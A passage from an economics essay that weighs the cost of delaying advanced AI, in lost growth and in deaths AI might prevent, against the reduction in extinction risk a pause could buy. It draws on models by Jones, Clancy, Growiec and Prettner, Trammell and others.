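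Clancy then adds the value of longer lives. US life expectancy has long risen by about 0.1 years a year. Going from 2% to 2.1% is a 5% increase in the pace of progress, so Clancy assumes life expectancy also rises 5% faster that year, which gives each person an extra 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At $282,000 for a year of life, the lowest value the US health department uses, this is worth $1,410 a person and $479 billion in total. Together, the income and health gains come to $1.2 trillion. With the department's highest value, $1.5 million, the total would be $3.3 trillion.

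The sum is deliberately rough. It keeps the gain at $90, although the gain would grow with the economy, and it doesn't discount later years. These two shortcuts cancel out if the discount rate equals the growth rate of 2%. Clancy's fuller model, which includes discounting, population change and people not yet born, also gives $1.2 trillion. *What is progress worth?* explains that the model calculates the yearly cash payments that would leave people as well off as the extra progress would, and then the money needed today to fund those payments.

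Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has used Clancy's calculation to argue against pausing AI. The calculation does show that slowdowns too small to notice can be very expensive. But Clancy estimated the value of faster progress in general, and a pause in AI development would slow only the progress that depends on new AI. If Acemoglu is right, AI adds 0.07 points a year, and losing all of it for a year would cost less than Clancy's tenth of a point. If AI would raise growth to 10%, a year's delay would cost 80 times as much as Clancy's example. The cost of a pause therefore depends on which growth forecast is right, and the $1.2 trillion figure is not evidence for either one.

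The larger problem is that Clancy compares two futures in which everybody survives, so the calculation puts no value on reducing the risk of catastrophe. Clancy values a year of life at $282,000, which makes 40 more years worth about $11 million. Lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is then worth $38 trillion for the United States alone. A pause that cost $1.2 trillion would be worth its cost if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points, or about one chance in 3,000.

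A pause would have to reduce the risk by much more if AI would be transformative. Eighty times Clancy's figure is about $100 trillion, assuming that health improves in step with growth, and losing that much would be justified only by a cut in risk of at least 2.6 percentage points. This is four times the 0.65 points from the formula in the previous section, mainly because Clancy's rough sum counts every extra dollar in full, no matter how rich people have become. Krier's argument therefore has some force against a pause that would barely reduce the risk, but people who think a year of safety work would cut it by several points can accept Clancy's dollar values and still want the pause.

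### What GDP leaves out

GDP, the usual measure of output, counts what people pay for things, which can be far less than what they are worth to them. If a free chatbot gives someone good legal advice that would have cost $500, GDP may even fall, because a lawyer has lost a client. Similarly, a new drug that cures a deadly disease adds only its sale price to GDP, so a cheap cure adds very little. Clancy avoids part of this problem by valuing longer lives separately, but this approach risks counting a medical benefit twice, once as output and once as years of life.

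GDP can also overstate what people would lose. Xinhua reports that technology investment is helping to support US growth this year, but people don't consume data centres directly. If a pause stopped firms from building more of them, measured output might fall at once, while some of the workers, steel and electricity became available for other uses. And if AI let people work less, the extra free time would benefit them but count as a loss in GDP. Some of the forecasters with the highest growth estimates told the Forecasting Research Institute that US GDP might stop being a relevant measure in a radically changed world.

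### Whether the lost output comes back

The delayed economy eventually catches up if AI raises growth only temporarily. Suppose AI brings 20 years of 10% growth, after which growth returns to 2%. The delayed economy has the same 20 years of fast growth, starting one year later. In year 21 it still grows at 10% while the other economy grows at 2%, and by the end of that year the two are the same size. The output lost in the meantime still adds up to 4.6 times today's annual output, before discounting.

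In Clancy's example, an extra burst of progress gives a permanent lead because it adds to a process that never ends. The gains from advanced AI might instead have a limit, which the world would reach a year later if AI were delayed by a year. Acemoglu's estimate covers ten years of gains. If the gains stopped there, a year's delay would cost the world about $1 trillion in total, and output after the tenth year would be no lower than without the delay.

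The economy could also lose less than a full year of benefits. If chips get cheaper and firms learn to use existing models during the wait, the new models might spread faster once they arrive. A pause that frightened investors away would increase the loss, since growth in models like GATE depends on earlier investment.

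## How quickly extra wealth stops mattering

Dollar figures for lost output overstate what people would lose, because an extra dollar matters less to people once AI has made them richer. How much they overstate it depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. This is the curvature, γ, which the worked example set at 2.

### A curve with a ceiling

Economists often assume that when consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by the same percentage at every level of wealth. That percentage is γ. If someone's consumption doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to them as before when γ is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2 and an eighth when it is 3. The formula for the value of a year is

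u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average and ū is a constant. When γ is exactly 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, which gives *log utility*.

Economists call this *constant relative risk aversion*, because a person with this utility function is equally willing to gamble a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor. Someone with log utility would be barely willing to accept a coin toss that either doubled or halved their consumption permanently. For the same chance of doubling it, someone with a curvature of 2 would risk losing no more than a third, and someone with a curvature of 3 no more than a quarter.

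If γ is above 1, the exponent 1 − γ is negative, so the second term shrinks towards zero as people get richer. Utility rises towards ū but never passes it. In the worked example, ten times today's consumption would raise an average American's utility from 6 to 6.9, close to the ceiling of 7, and another tenfold increase would add only 0.09. Under log utility, every tenfold increase adds 2.3, however rich the person already is.

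### Putting a value on being alive

Curvature is enough to compare amounts of money, but comparing money with survival also requires a constant, ū, that gives life itself a value. Without ū, utility at a curvature of 2 would be −1/c, which is negative at every level of wealth. If death counts as zero, everyone would then be better off dead, however rich they were. We can't infer the size of ū from how people save or gamble with money, because they keep ū whichever choice they make.

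Jones therefore chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today. This makes ū equal to 6 under log utility, 7 at a curvature of 2, and 6.5 at a curvature of 3.

As people get richer, extra money matters less to them while life keeps its value, so they will give up a larger share of their consumption to stay alive. Someone who consumes twice the average would value a year of life at 13 times their own consumption if utility has a curvature of 2, but only 6.7 times under log utility. Growth can therefore make a society more careful. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticises models that treat stagnation as perfectly safe, partly because richer societies will pay more for safety. It finds that if dangerous technologies already exist, the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero.

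### How much risk growth can justify

In Jones's simpler model, society can switch on an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and all the growth and risk then arrive at once. Another year is worthwhile as long as people value 10% more consumption above avoiding a 1% risk of death. People today value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and society should switch the AI on. It should switch the AI off when people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

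| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, bearing it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so society should never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. Curvature affects when to stop using the AI, but whether to start depends only on the growth rate, the risk and the value of life today. With 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7% a year.

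In Jones's second model, which supplied the worked example, the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start. If AI raises growth to 10% but doesn't change death rates, the risk cutoff is 35% at a curvature of 1.01 (almost log utility), 4.9% at a curvature of 2, and 1.9% at a curvature of 3.

Even infinite wealth makes little difference at the higher curvatures. If AI made consumption infinite on its first day, the cutoffs would be 7.1% and 2.6%. At a curvature of 2, a future of ordinary 2% growth is worth 325 consumption-years and a future of infinite consumption is worth 350, so infinite wealth adds less than 8% to what ordinary growth would provide. The cutoff is lower still for people who care more about the distant future. It falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when Jones discounts the future much less, because extinction then destroys more value and the gain from getting rich early is still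 small.

With log utility or less curvature, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and few people seem likely to accept it. But we can't work out the right curvature just by rejecting this conclusion. These cutoffs all leave out longer lives. Including them raises the cutoffs to between 25% and 30% at curvatures of 2 and 3.

### A limit on the cost of delay

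The growth term in the cost of delay is (g1 − g0)/(R + (γ − 1) × g1). If AI leaves the death rate at 1%, this term is the whole cost and R is 2%. If AI also raises growth to 10%, each person loses 4 consumption-years from a year's delay under log utility, 0.67 at a curvature of 2 and 0.36 at a curvature of 3. With average consumption at $40,000 a year, these losses are worth $160,000, $27,000 and $15,000 respectively.

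| Growth after AI | Curvature 1 | Curvature 1.5 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 14 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Infinite | No limit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The bottom row follows from the formula. The numerator is always smaller than g1 and the denominator is always larger than (γ − 1) × g1, so the growth term cannot exceed 1/(γ − 1). At a curvature of 2, a person who waits a year for infinite wealth spends that year at 6 instead of 7 and loses one consumption-year. AI's effects on the economy cannot increase that loss unless they also change the ceiling.

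A year's delay loses 3.5 times as much output if growth is 30% rather than 10%. Under log utility, where curvature is 1, the loss of wellbeing rises in step with the loss of output, but at a curvature of 2 it rises by less than a third. Whether growth will reach 10% or 30% therefore matters much less to the loss of wellbeing if curvature is 2 than if it is 1.

The break-even risk reduction varies less than the cost, because high growth also makes the future that a catastrophe would destroy more valuable. At 10% growth with no fall in deaths, it is 0.73 percentage points under log utility, 0.31 at a curvature of 1.5, 0.20 at 2 and 0.11 at 3. Delaying a future by a year loses at most the share of its value that discounting and deaths remove in that year, which is 2% here, so cutting risk by two percentage points would justify a year's delay at any growth rate and any curvature.

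In Jones's simpler model, growth stops when the AI does. Houlden extends the model by letting ordinary growth of 2% continue, so people give up less by stopping the AI because they will get richer anyway. At a curvature close to 1, this change reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk from 31% to 14%.

In Houlden's model, society can also choose how long to pause before using the AI, while safety work cuts the yearly risk by about a tenth each year. With low curvature, the best pause was either 5 years, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, or 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%, depending on the other assumptions. With higher curvature, the original results showed no worthwhile pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had caused the program to miss the best answer in some cases, and that the corrected code did find worthwhile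 pauses with higher curvature. The original results are therefore poor evidence against pausing.

### Why another model tolerates almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of curves but reach far more cautious conclusions. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without AI with 30% after AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy, and discount the future at 3%. Under log utility, society should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% at 2. At a curvature of 1.5, society should never build the AI if the danger would keep growing with consumption.

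Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's almost entirely because of the value they place on being alive. They set utility to zero at subsistence, the least consumption that keeps a person alive, and don't fit it to what people pay for safety. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times subsistence. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for consumption, compared with the usual $250,000. At a curvature of 2, it is worth 47,000 years of consumption.

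If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16% at a curvature of 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% at a curvature of 2. The subsistence level is also implausibly low. One part in 47,000 of consumption is 85 cents a year for someone who consumes $40,000. If subsistence were $400 a year, the tolerable risk at a curvature of 1.5 would be about 6%.

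Their case for spending more on safety doesn't depend on this choice. Under log utility, they find that society should give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. Both figures are large because extinction would mean losing a future of 30% growth.

### What people's choices reveal about curvature

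Curvature averages about 1.5 or 1.6 across many American and British estimates. But researchers infer it from several kinds of behaviour, and the results differ enough to change the estimated cost of delay severalfold.

The most direct evidence comes from how people treat financial risk. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they put average risk aversion at 1 in economics research and between 2 and 7 in finance. They also found that economists tend to assume more risk aversion in their models than the estimates support. If the figure of 1 is right, the cost of delay has no ceiling and Jones's more cautious results don't apply.

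How people change their working hours when their pay changes is another clue to the curvature. Suppose a woman's wage rises by 10% and her hours stay the same. At a curvature of 2, each dollar becomes about 17% less valuable to her, so an hour's work is worth less to her than before and we would expect her to work less. Under log utility, the higher wage and the lower value of each dollar cancel out. In 2006 the economist Raj Chetty applied this reasoning to existing studies of working hours and found an average curvature of about 1. If the curvature were above 2, people would cut their hours more sharply after a pay rise than any of those studies had found.

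Researchers can ask people to rate their satisfaction with life, often from 0 to 10, and compare the answers with income, which avoids inferring anything from people's choices. Richard Layard and colleagues estimated a curvature of about 1.26 this way in 2008. The method assumes that moving from 4 to 5 is as large an improvement as moving from 8 to 9, and that different people use the scale in the same way.

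*Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) argues that none of these methods can measure the value of extra income without strong assumptions. Someone who refuses a fair bet may have little use for more money, or may dislike gambling. Someone who saves for retirement may prefer a steady standard of living. This is a serious objection to using risk-taking to estimate the loss from a year of delay that is certain to happen. It matters less for the risk cutoff, because building a dangerous AI is itself a gamble, so people's attitudes to gambling are part of what we want to know.

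In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony defends a curvature above 1 with an argument from investing. An investor with log utility (a curvature of 1) would follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to bet, but many professionals find the rule too volatile, and it can lead to large losses if they misjudge the odds. Nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe well, so extra caution seems sensible. Harsimony also finds that the acceptable risk ranges from 8% to 52%, depending on how a larger population is assumed to add to total welfare.

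The larger weakness of all this evidence is its narrow range of incomes. The research organisation Equitable Growth (2025) reports that academics know little about the value of extra income below about $14,000 a year or above $140,000. A household on $45,000 would leave that range after about 12 years of 10% growth. Commenters on an online forum went further, doubting that the habits of people today could show how much wealth would matter to digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Current estimates are a reasonable guide for the first decade after AI, but the ceiling is an extrapolation.

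### Whether new goods raise the ceiling

The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would find that each extra horse adds less to wellbeing than the last, and would conclude that wellbeing has a ceiling, which is true if horses are all anyone can buy. But a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with a million horses and nothing else, so the ceiling must have risen as people invented other things to buy.

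In Trammell's model, each good can provide only a limited amount of utility, and total utility is the sum across all goods. Doubling the number of goods, while spending as much on each as before, doubles utility. A new good raises the limit on total utility only if no quantity of the old goods can replace it. Bigger loaves of bread wouldn't count as a new good, because people could already buy two loaves.

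This could greatly increase the loss from delay. Suppose AI brought infinite wealth at once and its inventions doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14. At a curvature of 2, waiting a year would then lose people 8 consumption-years instead of 1. The break-even risk reduction would rise from 0.29 to 1.1 percentage points.

Trammell thinks new goods may also explain a puzzle about investors. They accept low returns to avoid the risk of shares, which suggests high curvature, but they also save for a future in which they expect to be richer, which suggests low curvature. Saving makes more sense if the future will offer better things to buy. If people's attitude to risk implied a curvature of 3 and their saving implied 1.5, the range of goods would be growing half as fast as consumption. Trammell doesn't claim this is the main explanation, and changing habits or competition with neighbours could produce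 the same pattern.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses historical data to test the idea. The value of a statistical life equals the value of a person's remaining life divided by the value of one more dollar. The paper estimates changes in the value of a dollar from interest rates, which lets it calculate how much better life has become without assuming a ceiling on how good life can get. By this method, life in the United States has improved more than fivefold since 1940, while applying a fixed curve relating consumption to well-being gives only about a doubling.

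That is a large gap, but the evidence for it is fragile. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the calculation implies that life is now less than half as good as it was in 1940. The timing of the changes also raises doubts. In one version of the calculation, which Trammell and Jones presented in March 2026, lifetime utility rose by 10% a year in the 1940s and 7% in the 1960s, then fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024. Computers, mobile phones and the internet spread during that last period and should have had an obvious positive effect.

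Their most persuasive example is Nathan Rothschild, a very rich banker who died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an antibiotic. But an antibiotic would have helped him by extending his life, and the formula already counts longer lives in its mortality term. To raise the growth term, AI would have to invent things that make life much better in other ways. It might well do so, and GDP could then be a bad measure of the improvement. Trammell expects that once general-purpose robots can build more of themselves, either prosperity or GDP could explode without the other.

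Standard growth models exaggerate how far richer people will turn from consumption to other things, according to the abstract of Trammell's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023). If there is always something new worth buying, people may not become as cautious as a fixed curve predicts.

### The poor lose more by waiting

Jones expects poor people to accept more risk from AI than rich people would, and high curvature widens that gap. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, so they would accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year in exchange for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

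High curvature means that a smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify delay for everyone, but it also makes the poor and the rich disagree more about whether to wait. With 10% growth for everyone and no fall in deaths, the break-even risk reduction under high curvature is 0.40 percentage points for someone on half the average, 0.20 for someone on the average and 0.10 for someone on twice the average. Under log utility the figures are much closer together, at 0.78, 0.73 and 0.68.

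An estimate in dollars counts every dollar equally, even though an extra dollar matters less to a richer household. Equitable Growth recommends multiplying gains and losses by 5 for households with incomes of about $14,000 and by 0.2 for those with incomes of $140,000. The US government endorsed weights of this kind in 2023 and withdrew the guidance in 2025, according to Hammitt. The weights matter a lot for AI because nobody knows who would receive the extra income. With these weights, the $10 trillion of output lost in the first year at 10% growth counts as $2 trillion if it would all have gone to households with incomes of $140,000, and as $50 trillion if it would all have gone to households with incomes of $14,000.

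Most of the world's poor consume far less than $14,000 a year, and how badly the curve fits them depends on γ. In the worked example, the curve gives life a negative value when consumption is below $5,700 a year. That threshold rises to about $11,000 if γ is 3 and falls to $2,500 if γ is 1.5. Under log utility it is about $100, so the curve at least gives sensible answers for people living on a few dollars a day. For someone who consumes $4,000 a year, log utility gives a break-even risk reduction of 0.92 percentage points, a quarter more than for an average American, if their income would also grow by 10% a year.

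## Deaths per year of slowdown

In the worked example, deaths that AI would have prevented made up more than three quarters of the cost of a year's delay. People who want AI developed faster often count only those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so by their argument each year of slowdown means 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented.

### Who dies, and of what

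The headline figure is accurate. Statistics Times (2025) reports the United Nations estimate of 62.39 million deaths in 2024, or about 170,000 a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the total for 2025 at 63 million. The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, a separate count by thousands of researchers, gives a slightly lower total. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) estimates that 60.1 million people died in 2023, including 4.67 million children under five.

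Non-communicable diseases cause about 75% of deaths, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, with heart diseases causing 32% of all deaths and cancers 18%. Infectious diseases cause about 14%, and most of the rest are injuries and deaths around birth.

If every death counts equally and the risk of extinction is small, a delay breaks even when it reduces that risk by the share of the world's population that would die because of the delay. *All countries*, a table of UN data from the French demographic institute INED, gives a world death rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people a year. So if AI would prevent every death, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.77 percentage points to break even. If AI would prevent only some kinds of death, a smaller cut would be enough.

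| Deaths AI would end | Lives lost to a year's delay | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63 million | 0.77 points |
| Non-communicable diseases | 47 million | 0.58 points |
| Heart diseases | 20 million | 0.25 points |
| Cancers | 11 million | 0.14 points |
| Infectious diseases | 9 million | 0.11 points |

### The argument and the people who make it

The journalist Kelsey Piper made this argument in *The Costs of Caution* (2023). Piper wrote that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all deaths, but that only tens of thousands of top researchers are working on it. AI could add the equivalent of hundreds of millions of researchers, all better than the best humans. On this view, someone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should see a good chance of finding one within years of AI becoming able to do researchers' work. Piper still wants AI to slow down. Faster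 AI might have been the best chance for Piper's grandparents, who were in their nineties, to live much longer, but the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high to Piper.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that any slowdown of AI will lead to deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He has also dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, so he sees nothing to weigh against those deaths. Anyone who takes the risk seriously has to apply the same standard to deaths from launching AI as to deaths from delaying it. A launch with a 1% chance of killing everyone would kill 83 million people on average, more than die of all causes in a year.

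Barnett gives the more careful version, which treats the world's yearly death rate as a threshold that the benefit of a pause must exceed. All three versions depend on the same premises: advanced AI would prevent these deaths, it would do so for everyone, and each year of delay would postpone prevention by a full year.

Whether AI could prevent most deaths depends largely on how fast medical research and trials can move, which is the subject of the next section. Even if it could, the premise that it would do so for everyone looks doubtful, because so many people die of things that doctors can already prevent. In Haiti, 58 of every 1,000 children die before age five, compared with 2.3 in Japan. Haitian children mostly need the vaccines, clean water and hospitals that Japanese children already have. AI might help by making Haiti richer or its health workers more effective, but discovering new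 drugs wouldn't be enough.

The final premise may also be false, because laboratories could still use existing models during a pause in frontier AI development. The calculations below nonetheless assume that a year of delay postpones every medical benefit by a year.

### Why slow adoption doesn't reduce the loss

A one-year delay could lead to 62 million more deaths if AI would eventually save that many people every year, even if it saved far fewer in its first year. Suppose AI would take five years to reach the point of preventing 50 million deaths a year. If a one-year delay pushed each stage of that progress back by a year, it would lead to 50 million more deaths in total.

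| Deaths prevented (millions) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on time | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| AI a year late | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Lives lost to the delay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The losses add up to 50 million, exactly one year at the steady level. This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let D(t) be the deaths that AI prevents in year t if it comes on time. A year's delay means D(t) − D(t − 1) fewer deaths prevented in year t. When we add these losses from the first year to year T, every term cancels except D(T). Once prevention has levelled off, D(T) is the steady level, however quickly or evenly prevention rose.

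If hospitals took 50 years to adopt AI's discoveries, a year's delay would still lead to 50 million more deaths, a million a year for 50 years. Slow adoption therefore postpones these deaths without reducing their number.

If prevention rises steadily over 20 years, a 3% discount rate reduces the loss from 50 million deaths to the equivalent of 37 million deaths now, and a 7% rate reduces it to 26 million. Some people would not discount lives at all, because a death in 20 years is as bad for the person who dies as a death today.

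Ordinary medical progress would continue during a delay, which also reduces the loss. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) estimates that the age-adjusted death rate fell by 30.5% between 2000 and 2023, or about 1.6% a year. Suppose AI would make the rate fall by 5% a year until almost nobody died. A year without AI would still bring the ordinary 1.6%, so it would set medicine back by about two thirds of a year. With 63 million deaths a year and a population of constant size and age, the delay would lead to about 43 million more deaths. If AI would make the rate fall by 20% a year, ordinary progress would make up for much less of the delay, and the figure would be 58 million.

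The population will not stay the same size and age, though. Since 1950 the age-adjusted death rate has fallen by two thirds, yet the number of deaths has risen by 35% because there are more people and more of them are old. According to the UN projection reported by Statistics Times, annual deaths will nearly double to 123 million by 2100. The later advanced AI arrives, the more people will die during an added year of delay. But the United Nations expects more than half of those who die in the late 2050s to be 80 or older, compared with 17% in 1995, so many of them would have had few years left anyway.

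### Why years of life are a better count

A count of deaths treats the deaths of old and young people as equal, and it also makes Europe look less healthy than Africa. INED's table lists 11.4 deaths a year per 1,000 people in Europe and 7.5 in Africa, although Europeans can expect to live 15 years longer. Europe's death rate is higher because a larger share of its people are old.

The GBD researchers also count years of life lost. For each death, this is how much longer someone of that age could expect to live at the lowest death rates found in any country. A death at 20 therefore counts for much more than one at 80. The total for 2023 was 1.81 billion life-years, or about 30 years per death and 80 days per person alive.

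Counting lost years of life instead of deaths gives more weight to people who die young. Infectious diseases, malnutrition and conditions around pregnancy and birth caused 17% of deaths but 31% of lost years, because they kill so many children. Each of these deaths accounted for about 54 lost years on average, compared with 25 for all other deaths. Counted this way, deaths that existing medicine can already prevent make up a larger share of the loss, and deaths from cancer, heart disease and other conditions that need new treatments make up a smaller one.

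Counting life-years instead of deaths also lowers the break-even risk reduction. Extinction would kill people of every age, who have about 40 years left on average, while most people who die in an ordinary year are much older than the average person. Killing all eight billion people would destroy about 330 billion life-years. The 1.81 billion lost in a year is 0.55% of that, so a year's delay would have to cut the risk by 0.55 percentage points to break even, compared with 0.77 if every death counts equally. The 40-year average assumes today's death rates. If AI gave everyone the best-case lifespan that the GBD figure assumes, extinction would destroy more years and the threshold would be lower.

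Life-years still leave out illness unless they are adjusted for quality. Delaying treatment for dementia or childhood blindness would cause a great deal of harm that the GBD's count of lost years doesn't include.

### What a year's delay in ending cancer would cost

*The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* (Philipson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a dollar value on ending cancer deaths in the United States. It makes a case for medical research in general, not for AI, but we can use its results to estimate the cost of delay.

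They first apply the 2023 cancer death rate for each age group to population forecasts, which gives 30.7 million deaths between 2030 and 2064. They then estimate how much longer these people would otherwise have lived, and lower that estimate in line with survival rates for breast, bowel, prostate and lung cancer, because cancer survivors still tend to die earlier than others. The result is 380 million lost life-years, or about 12 per death. That is far fewer than the GBD's 30, partly because most Americans who die of cancer are old.

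In their main scenario, cancer deaths fall in a straight line to zero over ten years, which saves 339 million life-years by 2064. They value each life-year at $580,000, based on a review of how federal agencies value life, so the total gain is $197 trillion. The gain drops to $183 trillion if the decline takes 15 years and to $168 trillion if it takes 20.

Stretching the decline from 15 years to 20 therefore loses about $15 trillion. The delay grows from almost nothing for the earliest progress to five years for the last, so it averages 2.5 years, and each year of average delay costs about $6 trillion. The same calculation for stretching the decline from 10 years to 15 gives $5.6 trillion per year. Delaying the whole ten-year decline by one year would thus cost between $5 trillion and $6 trillion, or about $16,000 per American.

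The $197 trillion is roughly what Americans would lose if cancer deaths never ended. Quoting it as the cost of a one-year delay would exaggerate that cost more than thirtyfold. Ending the count in 2064 also affects the total but not the cost of a one-year delay, because cancer deaths would reach zero long before then with or without the delay.

At $580,000 per year of life, a loss of $16,000 equals only ten days of life. An American with 40 years left would accept that loss to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. The value of a life-year cancels out of this comparison. Jones's figure of $250,000 would reduce the dollar cost to about $2.4 trillion, but it would reduce the value of avoiding extinction in the same proportion.

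Delaying AI would be costly even if AI only reduced cancer deaths rather than ending them. Philipson and colleagues find that an 80% fall in cancer deaths over 20 years would be worth $134 trillion, about 70% of the gain in their main scenario. Their estimates are probably too high in one respect, because they assume death rates stay at their 2023 level. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and 2023. If it kept falling at that pace, it would be about 14% lower by 2035, leaving fewer deaths for AI to prevent. On the other hand, the estimates count only deaths, so they leave out the pain of cancer and the cost of treating it.

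### How longer lives change the acceptable risk

In Jones's model, a fall in the death rate has a far larger effect than growth does. The table gives the risk cutoffs with and without longer lives. AI raises growth from 2% to 10% in the first two columns of results and makes consumption infinite in the last.

| Curvature | Death rate stays at 1% | Death rate halves | Death rate halves, infinite wealth |
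|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29.0%. Making people infinitely rich as well adds only another 1.4 percentage points. Jones points out that this is because longer life is in the same units as extinction risk, while extra consumption counts only through a utility function with a ceiling.

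A simple calculation reproduces most of the result. If people are already so rich that more consumption adds nothing, the value of their future depends only on how fast it shrinks, which is the discount rate plus the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers that sum from 2% to 1.5%, so the cutoff is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Faster growth raises it slightly, to 26.5% or 29.0% depending on curvature. These two cutoffs are close because most of each comes from the lower death rate, whose effect here doesn't depend on curvature. Curvature matters much more when AI brings only growth.

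Jones notes that many people would not treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the cutoffs. A later section on whose lives count covers this further.

The assumption about ageing is at least as important. The model gives everyone a 1% chance of dying each year, whatever their age, so life expectancy is 100 years and halving the death rate doubles it to 200. The 1% is close to the overall death rate in the United States, which was roughly 0.9% in 2023, but real death rates double with about every eight years of adult age. If AI halved the risk of death at every age, people would gain only about eight years, because each person's risk would match the old risk of someone about eight years younger. A gain of 100 years would require AI to slow ageing itself. With a gain of eight years, someone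 with 40 years left would have 48, and the cutoff with no discounting or growth would be 1 − 40/48, or 17%.

### When the future counts almost fully

Jones gets much higher cutoffs by discounting the future less. When AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91% at curvatures of 2 and 3, and to 99% with almost log utility. Discounting the future less raises the cutoff here because AI lengthens lives. If it didn't, people who care more about the future would be more afraid of losing it, and the cutoff would fall.

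The result depends on how fast the future's value shrinks. In this version, the discount rate minus the birth rate is −0.45%. Adding the death rate gives a rate of decline of 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A flow worth 1 a year adds up to about 182 at the higher rate and 2,000 at the lower one, so a successful launch makes the future eleven times as valuable. Losing the future would be terrible, but in the model a future without AI is worth only about 9% of one with it.

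Most of this gain goes to people who don't exist yet. Jones assumes that births are a fixed percentage of the population. When fewer people die, more are alive to have children, so the population grows half a percentage point a year faster forever. After 500 years it is twelve times as large as it would have been. Someone who cares only about people now alive has no reason to accept a 91% risk for the sake of that larger population.

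Jones gives a second example to show that the fixed birth rate isn't essential. In it, the same number of people are born every year however large the population is, everyone lives for a fixed time, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population once and for all, and the cutoff is 50%. A 50% risk is still enormous, so the general point holds, but the fixed birth rate accounts for the difference between 50% and 91%.

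These cutoffs assume that the only alternative is never having AI, so none of them is an argument against waiting a year. With 10% growth and a curvature of 2, discounting less raises the risk cutoff from 29% to 91%, but it lowers the risk reduction needed to justify a year's wait from 0.65 percentage points to 0.51. The half-point fall in the death rate contributes 0.50 points in both cases, while the growth term shrinks almost to zero because less discounting makes the future worth much more. A person who would accept a 91% risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year if that would cut the risk by one percentage point.

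When future people count, even the half point depends on assuming a fixed birth rate. Under that assumption, deaths during the delay mean fewer descendants in every later generation, so the population never catches up. If the number of births is constant instead, the population reaches the same size a year later. The same cancellation as before then applies, and the delay loses only one year of the increase in population. If humanity lasts another thousand years, cutting risk by 0.05 percentage points would make up for that loss.

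## How fast AI could bring death rates down

A new medicine usually takes more than ten years to reach patients, and many people die before anyone finds a treatment for their disease. Estimates of the deaths caused by delaying AI assume that AI could greatly shorten that wait.

### A century of biology in ten years

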